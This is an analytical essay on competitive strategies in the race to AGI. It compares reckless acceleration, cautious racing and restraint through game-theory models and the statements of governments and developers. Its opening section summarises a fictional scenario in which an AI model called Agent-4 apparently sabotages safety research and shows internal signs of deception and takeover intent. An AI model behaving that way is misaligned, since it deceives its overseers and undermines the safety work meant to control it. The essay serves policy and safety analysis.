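# Reckless acceleration, cautious racing and restraint in the competition for AGI

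## What are the three options, and who chooses between them?

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the thinking work humans do, at least as well as they do. Governments are increasingly involved through export controls, investment rules and national AI plans. A competitor has three broad options. It can go as fast as possible to be first, cutting safety work wherever it causes delay (reckless acceleration). It can try to stay ahead of its rivals while using part of its lead for safety work (cautious racing). Or it can deliberately limit how capable its systems become or how fast it develops them (restraint). These names are categories for analysis. Hardly anyone calls their own policy reckless, and most authors divide the subject differently.

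*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives an example of the choice. In September 2027 an American developer, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that does AI research better than its human staff, and its Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind. Then researchers find that adding noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, as one would expect if the model had been sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also often detect concepts related to deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks. The evidence is circumstantial, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide what to do with the model.

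If OpenBrain accelerates recklessly, Agent-4 continues designing its own successor. Staff may patch whatever set off the alarms, but only if the patch takes almost no time. If OpenBrain races cautiously, it follows its safety team's request to shelve Agent-4, return to the weaker Agent-3, and use that to design a system people can inspect and trust, even if it is less capable. The company still intends to beat DeepCent, perhaps by two weeks instead of two months. If OpenBrain chooses restraint, it builds no successor until it can show that the successor is safe, even if DeepCent overtakes it. Restraint could also take the form of a treaty, negotiated by Washington, under which both companies stop. The less worried people in the story dismiss that idea as extreme and unlikely.

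The CEO proposes a compromise, extra safety training and better monitoring at almost full speed, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. This fits the description of cautious racing, but the leadership settles for quick fixes that make the warning signs go away without solving the problem. So a developer's own description of its policy is weak evidence of which option it is following. It is more useful to ask how much of its lead it would give up for safety, and what finding would make it stop.

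### What counts as racing

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and much of the writing on "the AGI race" is about superintelligence. An AI is aligned if it acts as its designers or users intend, which Agent-4 does not. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is superiority great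 enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a competitor as racing to AGI if its main aim in frontier AI is to speed up and get there before others. Such a competitor prioritizes avoiding rules and voluntary limits that would slow it down, and slowing its competitors. They also use "race" only for contests with a finish line, and only a decisive strategic advantage seems to them to provide one. They remark that there is no "GDP race", and a country that falls behind in growth can catch up later.

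Reckless acceleration fits this definition completely. Cautious racing fits less well, because a developer that holds a model back for testing is limiting itself, whatever it does to its rivals. It still counts as racing as long as the developer's main motive is to build AGI first. A developer that would rather lose first place than build an unsafe system is practicing restraint. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because few developers have had to show which they would choose.

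### Speed, safety and the rival

The options differ most visibly in speed, which is a matter of degree. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (flat out), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. In one pattern of play, called "pacing", the firm behind always races, while the firm ahead advances a chosen distance beyond the level that safety research has made safe, then pauses until either safety or the rival catches up. This is cautious racing with an explicit stopping rule. The paper draws on a September 2026 call for "pacing the frontier" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. The leader still accepts some danger in this pattern, because it pauses above the safe level.

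The three options also differ in how much of the effort goes to safety. A reckless competitor does only the safety work that doesn't slow it down. A cautious one uses some of its lead for testing and alignment research, so the time it has for safety depends on how far ahead it is, and with no lead it has little. Under restraint, the time for safety doesn't depend on a lead, because nobody is using that time to build the next system.

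Both kinds of racer have reason to hinder a rival, by keeping advanced chips from it or, at the extreme, by sabotage. The cautious racer may have the better reason, since it can use any time it adds to its lead to work on safety. A competitor that chooses restraint mostly wants the rival to do the same, and can try persuasion, inspection or threats.

Restraint therefore comes in two forms, and they face very different objections. Unilateral restraint holds whatever others do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk, was an example. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer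 paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the company's commitments now apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are keeping to the same standard.

That is a step towards mutual restraint, in which each side holds back because the other does. Between states, it would take a treaty or something like one. Rodriguez and Cox summarise one such scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the team behind *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves AI ever faster. AI still advances and the economy grows very fast, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment.

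Acceleration as a strategy also differs from accelerationism, the belief that faster technology is good in itself. One test is whether a person would still want to speed up if the rival dropped out. An accelerationist would. The case for racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, assumes among other things that another actor is racing or is likely to, and they say it loses its urgency without that assumption. The two positions do share arguments. Advocates of racing also argue that aligned AGI should come sooner because it could cure diseases and speed up growth, which doesn't depend on having a rival.

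### States and developers

A developer decides how fast to train its models, how much computing power its safety researchers get and when to release a product. It has few ways to make a competitor slow down, but a government can pass a law that binds every company in the country, restrict chip exports, negotiate with other governments, or attack a data centre. Developers and governments also have different motives. Models usually treat firms as maximising profit, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats states as caring mainly about survival, prosperity and their position among other states.

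Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that races among states, firms and researchers overlap, but simplify by assuming that each country steers its companies. This simplification matters for cautious racing because a country and its companies can have leads of different lengths. In *AI 2027*, a single company dominates the American field. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind. Suppose both competitors are American and the Chinese rival is two months behind OpenBrain. The United States could then use two months for safety, but OpenBrain could use only one before its American competitors caught up. The second month becomes usable only if something, most obviously a law,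 slows all the American companies together.

Governments and companies influence each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed particular regulations, such as rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would damage American prospects in the race with China. In that case, a company used the competition between states to gain freedom to move faster. But companies also ask governments for limits. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

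### Other authors' labels

The names in the literature match the three options only roughly.

| Source | Reckless acceleration | Cautious racing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues (RAND) | accelerated | baseline | no equivalent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | hands-off, or monopoly | monopoly, if pursued carefully | moratorium |
| Roussel and colleagues | race | race | pause |
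| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | racing | pacing | pausing |

RAND's "baseline" is the easiest option to misread. In that model, one of the two countries is certain to build AGI whatever they choose, and "accelerated" means getting there faster with less attention to risk. Two countries that both pick baseline have therefore agreed to be careful, but not to stop. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, count continued development with standard safety as racing, and attach a 15% risk of catastrophe to it. Building AGI with ordinary precautions can thus count as cooperation in one model and racing in the other, so it is worth checking how each defines its options before comparing their results.

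The strategies in *Superintelligence Strategy* differ partly in how they affect rivals. The hands-off strategy leaves developers free and opposes export controls on chips, so it allows fast development at home without slowing anyone abroad. In the monopoly strategy, one state builds superintelligence first and keeps sole control of it, but how careful that state is remains open. Hendrycks and colleagues favour a strategy they call multipolar, which fits none of the three options. States keep competing, but a threat of sabotage, known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), deters any of them from a bid for dominance.

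Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, instead sorts people by how soon they expect AGI and how much difference they think it will make. Sprinters think it is close, marathoners expect it to spread gradually through the economy, and sceptics suspect a bubble. Webster counts Amodei as a sprinter, but a year later Amodei was calling for slower progress, so we cannot infer which option someone will choose from their belief that AGI is near.

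### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Much of the argument over these options rests on two small games. In each, players A and B can either hold back or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these figures for the prisoner's dilemma, which is how they think advocates of racing see the world:

| | B holds back | B races |
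|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, so racing is its dominant strategy. The same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own move. A promise to hold back does not help here, because a player that believes the promise still gains by racing.

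Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous, even for the winner, that a different game describes it better. This is the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by copying B. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Neither player has a dominant strategy, and the game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both players prefer mutual restraint, but they can still end up racing because each may doubt the other. The game's older name, the stag hunt, comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security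 Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the classic treatment in international relations, adds that merely voicing doubts about whether the others will stay makes them more likely to leave.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player would most like to race alone, with mutual restraint second. The trust dilemma reverses that order. In both games, mutual racing is third and holding back alone is last. The order of the payoffs therefore matters more than their size, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show when they revise their own figures. They first argue that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit and lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1, but racing remains the dominant strategy because the order is unchanged. Then they question whether the winner would really dominate, lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

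That last step supports restraint less than it seems to. Racing alone and mutual restraint both have a payoff of 3, so racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A firm case for restraint requires either a slightly lower payoff for racing alone or their further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

The size of the payoffs does matter once a player is unsure what the other will do. With the payoffs in the trust dilemma above, A does better on average by holding back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above one in nine. If the 10 were a 3, the order of the payoffs would be the same, but A would need better than even odds. How much trust A needs therefore depends on how bad a race would be compared with what restraint offers.

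Both tables also treat the players as equals, which real competitors seldom are. Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead and find a case they call "subversion". The leader is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, so it pauses, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and races.

### The security dilemma

Doubt about the other side can come from honest precautions. Jervis uses the term "security dilemma" for the problem that many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The problem hardly arises between private citizens, since bars on a window don't threaten the neighbours. But Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, and any navy big enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut their trade. Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the dilemma is how much a state stands to lose if it holds back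 and the other side does not. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. According to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

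AI development does poorly on that last condition. A large data centre looks much the same from outside whether its owner wants to dominate or only fears being dominated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who did not think a race to AGI was under way when they wrote, warn that a state that starts racing out of fear of its rival may convince the rival that it has to race too.

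## Why would anyone choose to accelerate despite the danger?

People who want their country to race to AGI usually argue that losing would be worse than the dangers of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this view, trace it to four premises:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.
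4. A rival is racing to AGI or is likely to.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks the argument became prominent only in 2024, largely through two essays, *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei of Anthropic and *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner (2024). *Situational Awareness* defends all four premises at length.

Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected that this forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, but AI has advanced so fast since then that the objection is now weaker. The forecast matters mainly because it creates urgency. If AGI were fifty years away, a country could safely let a rival get ahead for a while.

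The case that AGI would give its leader a decisive advantage starts with the ability to run many copies that do research at once. Aschenbrenner expects this to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade and economic growth in the tens of percent a year. He thinks the leader could even disarm a nuclear power, using better sensors to find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage its forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The argument depends heavily on this claim, because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to dominate. He believes a two-year lead would mean complete dominance and a lead of months might be enough. Nobody has built any of these weapons, and other authors doubt that a small lead would give the leader that much power.

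Aschenbrenner thinks it matters who wins because he fears a dictatorship that never ends. A ruler whose police and soldiers are robots programmed to obey would not have to worry about coups and uprisings, as past dictators did. He says he isn't relying on American values being better. He doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to protect the means by which free societies discover and correct their mistakes.

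A state can find the argument for racing persuasive even if it doesn't fear that a rival will spread its political system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a hostile state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat even if it never tried to do so. But this appeal to self-interest works for any state. A Chinese official could make the same argument with the names of the countries swapped, and as more officials in either capital believe it, its premise that the rival is racing becomes more accurate.

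In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should assume China would race once its leaders grasped what AGI meant, though he did not say it was already racing. Most of his evidence concerns what China could do rather than what it intends. It could make chips that he judged two to three times worse value than Nvidia's, but chip manufacturing is a small part of a data centre's cost. In a decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal what it lacked, since someone could pass on an American laboratory's key algorithms in an hour's call. However, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China's government is pursuing other goals.

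### Why not a treaty instead?

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", though someone could accept all four premises and conclude that the two countries should agree to stop. He argues that governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would be tempted to break out, or make a sudden dash for AGI while the other held back, and would know that the other was tempted too.

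He compares this with nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. Agreements that leave each side very few weapons, or that are made while technology is changing fast, are less stable because a secret crash programme could give a cheat an overwhelming advantage. If a few months' lead on AGI is decisive, a ban on AGI has the same weakness. Of the two games above, he thinks the competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises don't help, because the gain from racing while the other side holds back is so large.

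This is the strongest part of the case, because it explains why a country might race even if it would prefer that nobody did. But as Mateusz points out, racing is justified only if it leaves the United States better off than any alternative would, after rivals have reacted. Finishing ahead of China isn't enough, because an arms race can leave both sides worse off even if one ends up relatively stronger. China might start its own crash programme, or attack before the American one succeeded. Advocates usually answer that China would race anyway, so American restraint would gain nothing. The whole argument then depends on a prediction about Chinese behaviour.

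### Benefits and safety research

Advocates also want AGI's benefits, such as cures for diseases, to come sooner. But we would lose only a year of those benefits by waiting a year, while a catastrophe could prevent all of them, so the argument works only if the extra speed adds very little risk.

Another argument is that speed helps safety research. Alignment researchers need to know how to control systems at least as capable as people, and results from weaker systems may not apply to them. Capable systems can also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one and use it to align stronger models, and Google DeepMind also hopes to use AI to help oversee AI. If safety research can advance only as fast as the models do, slowing the models also slows safety research and achieves little.

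Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing gives researchers less time to study and work with each generation of systems. If a generation would normally last a year, four generations would allow four years of safety work, but only two if racing doubled the speed of development. The racer's researchers would have had better systems to work with by any given date, but less time to prepare for any given level of capability. If the danger depends on how capable the systems are, preparation should be compared at each level of capability, and the racer reaches every dangerous level less prepared.

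The racer could make up the difference if its safety researchers got twice as much done each month. But competition tends to draw people and computing power towards building the next model. OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence in 2024, and had reportedly failed to give the team the promised fifth of the company's computing power.

The arithmetic holds only if a racer moves at double speed the whole way. A developer that hurried to a useful level and then stayed there for a year would have both good systems and time to use them. So the need for frontier systems is a reason to reach a given level, but not to hurry past it. However, the developer has to be able to stop, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing makes that much harder. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system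 stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. Safety research widens that range, and testing shows when a system is about to leave it. But testing is of little use to a developer that will go ahead whatever the results. Much current safety research consists of such tests, so racing reduces the value of the work that is supposed to make it safe.

Alignment also removes only some of the danger. A perfectly obedient AGI could still help someone seize power, or frighten a rival into a preventive war. And people could hand over more and more decisions to obedient systems because their competitors did, until nobody was really in charge. These problems require laws, institutions and agreements between governments, which do not develop faster just because AI does. AI may help a little, and there is some evidence that language models can improve political discussion. But legislatures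 still have to debate bills, and a race encourages developers to keep secret much of what legislators need to know.

### AI that improves AI

The last supporting argument is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one.

Suppose the leader's systems take eight months to double in capability, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path two months later. After 14 months the leader has completed three doublings (8 + 4 + 2) and the rival two. Six weeks later the leader has completed five, and the rival still hasn't finished its third. The rival is still two months behind, but the gap in capability has grown from a factor of two to more than four. Real progress would run into limits this example ignores, and how soon that would happen is one of the main points of disagreement about whether AGI would bring dominance.

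If leads do grow like this, being first is worth much more, and so is cheating on an agreement. Caution also becomes a greater disadvantage, because a pause of a few weeks at the wrong moment could lose more ground than a year's pause earlier on. Aschenbrenner worries in particular that China could steal a system able to do AI research and, by taking less care with it, go through the intelligence explosion faster than the country that built it.

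### Official support in the United States

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to ..." AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies the rating reserved for national priority projects. The recommendation lists no safety measures. All 12 commissioners approved the report. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover" on AGI.

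The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its title, which includes the words "Winning the Race", and its statement that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". However, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the Trump administration was more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor, and more concerned with keeping American chips and software dominant around the world. The plan may therefore mean a race for that dominance, which a country can want to win without wanting to build AGI first.

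In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports President Trump's response the next day: "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails, without naming any, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some safety measures, as long as the country kept its edge over China.

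The president's allies have gone further, dismissing the developers' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he advised both companies to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. To discipline companies, he would rely on product liability, which makes them pay for the harm their products cause, and he opposes having officials approve models. But a company that slowed down alone would get the worst outcome in both of the games above.

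Trump did not soften his message that autumn. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports his remark that robots would not be attacking people any time soon, and Porter (2026), in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*, reports that he praised the "riches" of AI in November, despite growing public opposition. Talking Points Memo recounts that he has been trying to rename artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", so his promises to speed up "super intelligence" may refer to AI of any kind, not necessarily to systems far better than humans at nearly everything.

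### The developers' version

Developers were using the argument about China well before 2024, and Mateusz collects several examples. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". In 2023 Altman told the Senate that one danger of regulation was that China or someone else would make faster progress, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang said "we have to make sure we move fastest on the technology". Schmidt and Wang later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes deterring bids for dominance instead. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, AI companies have used the threat from China to ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state laws and access to copyrighted data. OpenAI said that without these, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

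Money is part of the explanation. Mateusz counts the promise of great profits as a major reason for the industry's growth, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke put the leading companies' combined investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that raised money by promising to be first would find it hard to tell its investors that it had decided to come second. Some investors also argue for racing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk" of the technology. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his Stanford Digital Economy Lab profile (2024). Their financial interest is a reason to check their premises independently, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

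Developers who worry about safety have another argument, which assumes that AGI is coming whatever they do. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it builds AGI first, and 30% if a less careful rival does. If one of them is certain to succeed, dropping out raises the danger by ten percentage points, so the developer can still think it ought to continue despite the risk from its own work. Anthropic gave a similar reason for replacing its promise to pause.

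This argument depends mostly on the assumption that someone is certain to build AGI even if one developer drops out. If dropping out gave a better than one-in-three chance that nobody would build AGI, the same figures would favour dropping out. The comparison also treats the two risks as fixed, although a developer that stays in the race may push its rival to hurry, making both more dangerous. Each developer can also easily believe that it is the careful one, and if they all believe this, they will all stay in the race.

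As Mateusz describes it, Amodei's strategy for countries is an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in AI. The coalition would use military superiority as one source of leverage and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy.

### Denying the danger and accepting it

Trump and Sacks want to go fast mainly because they think the danger is exaggerated. If they are right, a country can try to be first without serious risk, and the only drawback of racing is the money and electricity it uses. They disagree with the advocates of restraint about facts, and a serious accident could settle the dispute. Johnson's position is harder to classify because he accepts that AI needs safety measures to stop it getting out of control, but treats keeping the lead over China as a priority alongside them.

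Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks during an intelligence explosion, and says humanity relied too much on luck to survive the Cold War. More evidence of danger wouldn't necessarily make him favour restraint, because he already counts the danger as a reason for democracies to be well ahead. His conclusion could change if there were evidence that a rival would stop too, and that others could detect it if the rival didn't.

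He therefore recommends cautious racing. He wants the United States to have a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years, so that it can "cash in" part of it for safety. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting rules on safety and the spread of the technology. With a lead of only two months, he predicts, the country would "almost certainly race, no holds barred", which is reckless acceleration by people who know how dangerous it is.

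In June 2026, Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, as a warning against regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). But Aschenbrenner's example of a necessary safety delay is six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would use up most or all of that lead.

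## When does competition make acceleration the rational choice?

A competitor that accelerates is more likely to finish first, but it also makes a catastrophe more likely. Economists and game theorists have modeled when the better chance of winning outweighs the added risk. The simplest model is the RAND study's game between two countries such as the United States and China.

### A game between two countries

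In the game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, the country that builds AGI first receives prize A, and the other receives a second prize B for adopting the technology later. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI carefully (the study's "baseline") or to accelerate. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

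Suppose the first prize is 100, the second is 20, and x is 0.3. Two careful countries expect 60 each, halfway between the prizes. A country that accelerates alone wins 70% of the time, so it expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, minus c. Its careful rival expects 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, minus c. If both accelerate, each expects 60 minus c. With c at 10, one country's payoffs are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
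|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 60 | 34 |
| **Accelerated** | 66 | 50 |

Accelerating is better in both columns, so both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, the payoffs change:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 60 | 24 |
| **Accelerated** | 56 | 40 |

The game has become a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and mutual care is now an equilibrium too.

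Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x whatever the rival does, and winning is worth A − B more than losing, so the gain from accelerating is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 0.2 × 80 = 16. Against a careful rival, accelerating also creates the danger, so it is rational only if c is less than 16. If the rival is already accelerating, the danger exists either way, so the country gains 16 by accelerating too, however large c is.

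When the danger, c, is only slightly above 16, restraint is possible but fragile. If a country thinks its rival will be careful with probability q, being careful is the better choice when q × c is more than 16. If c is 20, the country has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will be careful, but if c is 160, it only has to be more than 10% sure.

A danger of 16 is hard to interpret in practice, so we can instead suppose that acceleration brings some chance of a catastrophe that destroys both prizes. A country that accelerates alone then expects a payoff of 76 multiplied by the chance of survival. If its rival is careful, it does better to be careful too when the chance of catastrophe is above 21%. The 15% that Roussel and colleagues attach to racing would not be enough. Even if the loser got nothing and accelerating alone guaranteed victory, a risk above 50% would make mutual care stable,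 because two careful countries already each have an even chance of winning. The threshold would be higher only for someone who thinks losing is worse than the catastrophe itself.

The model also assumes that both countries agree about the danger. Suppose one believes c is 20 and the other believes it is 10. The second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first, if it knows this, will accelerate too. The first then ends up, by its own estimate, with 40 instead of 60. So a government that dismisses the danger can start a race that a more worried government then has to join.

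### Restraint over many rounds

Countries can change course as AGI gets closer, so Abraham and colleagues also analyse a game with many rounds. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which happens with probability p, both countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress and play again. The return is C for each if both are careful, and F for a country that accelerates while its rival is careful.

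If each country picks one policy and keeps to it until AGI arrives, mutual care is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The bracket is what a country gains overall by accelerating alone, which is 16 − 10 = 6 when c = 10. Careful development must make up for that with higher interim returns over an average of p/(1 − p) rounds. At p = 0.9 there are nine rounds, so careful development must return about 0.67 more per round than defecting. At p = 0.5 there is one round, so it must return 6 more, and at p = 0.1 it must return 54 more per round. So restraint is harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. If the faster developer earns more in the meantime, as it might by selling better products, this version of the game does not support restraint at c = 10.

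Restraint does better if countries can respond to each other. Suppose both are careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The defector now has better odds for only one round, but the danger remains until AGI arrives. If interim returns are the same whatever anyone does, the condition for restraint becomes

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With c at 10, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5%. A danger too small to prevent a race in the single-round game can therefore prevent one when the game is repeated. A round is effectively the time it takes to notice and respond to a rival's acceleration, so slow detection makes restraint less stable.

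The model keeps p fixed. If p instead falls as AGI approaches, both countries may foresee a time when restraint will fail. The threat to start a race deters less even before that time, since a race is coming anyway. This problem does not arise if the danger is above 16, because mutual care is stable even in the last round.

### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts at a later point, when AGI is nearly ready and each country expects the other to deploy it if it doesn't do so itself. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the country that deploys first (the leader) keeps all but a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. The payoffs are:

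- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both contain the expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D. A country that compares leading with following subtracts one payoff from the other, and this term cancels out. Leading is better when

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

This is the racing threshold, and it doesn't contain D. A country that simply asked whether deploying AGI was worth the risk would compare the leader's payoff with zero, and would need

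V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

This break-even value does rise with D. Suppose the investment costs 1, the chance of safe AGI is 0.8, and there is no second prize:

| | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing threshold | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Break-even value | 26.25 | 251.25 |

Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 10 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a country expects to lose 13 if it deploys and 20 if it lets its rival deploy. It therefore deploys, although both countries would be better off if neither did. If the catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, the expected losses are 193 and 200. Deploying is still better by 7, so making the catastrophe ten times worse does not change the decision.

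Tan states that the region exists if D > [πV(1 − 2S) − I]/(1 − π). This can't be right as a general condition, because it contains V and neither threshold does. Requiring the racing threshold to be below the break-even value, and rearranging, gives

D > SI / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]

for any S below one half. With no second prize, the region exists whenever a catastrophe would cost anything at all. With a second prize of a quarter and the other figures unchanged, the catastrophe has to cost more than 2.5. The correction leaves the main argument standing.

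Tan contrasts the AGI game with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so it weighs striking against peace, and a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike. In the AGI game, a country that waits is exposed to the same catastrophe as one that deploys.

The cancellation also leads Tan to predict that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, since it would mainly persuade people that D is larger. In RAND's game, by contrast, a disaster that raised the perceived danger from 10 to 20 would make mutual restraint possible. The two models therefore differ on whether a serious accident would make governments more cautious, which is a common hope in AI policy.

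### The saviour premium

The danger stops cancelling out if a country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. With no second prize, the advantage of leading over following becomes

π(own) × V − I + D × [π(own) − π(rival)].

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". The developer in Section 2 put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it built AGI and 30% if its rival did, so its premium is a tenth of D, the loss from a catastrophe. If D is 100, the premium is 10, and the developer would pay the investment cost of 1 and deploy even if AGI had no other value. If D is 1,000, the premium is 100. The developers most worried about catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they think they are more careful than their rivals. Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk.

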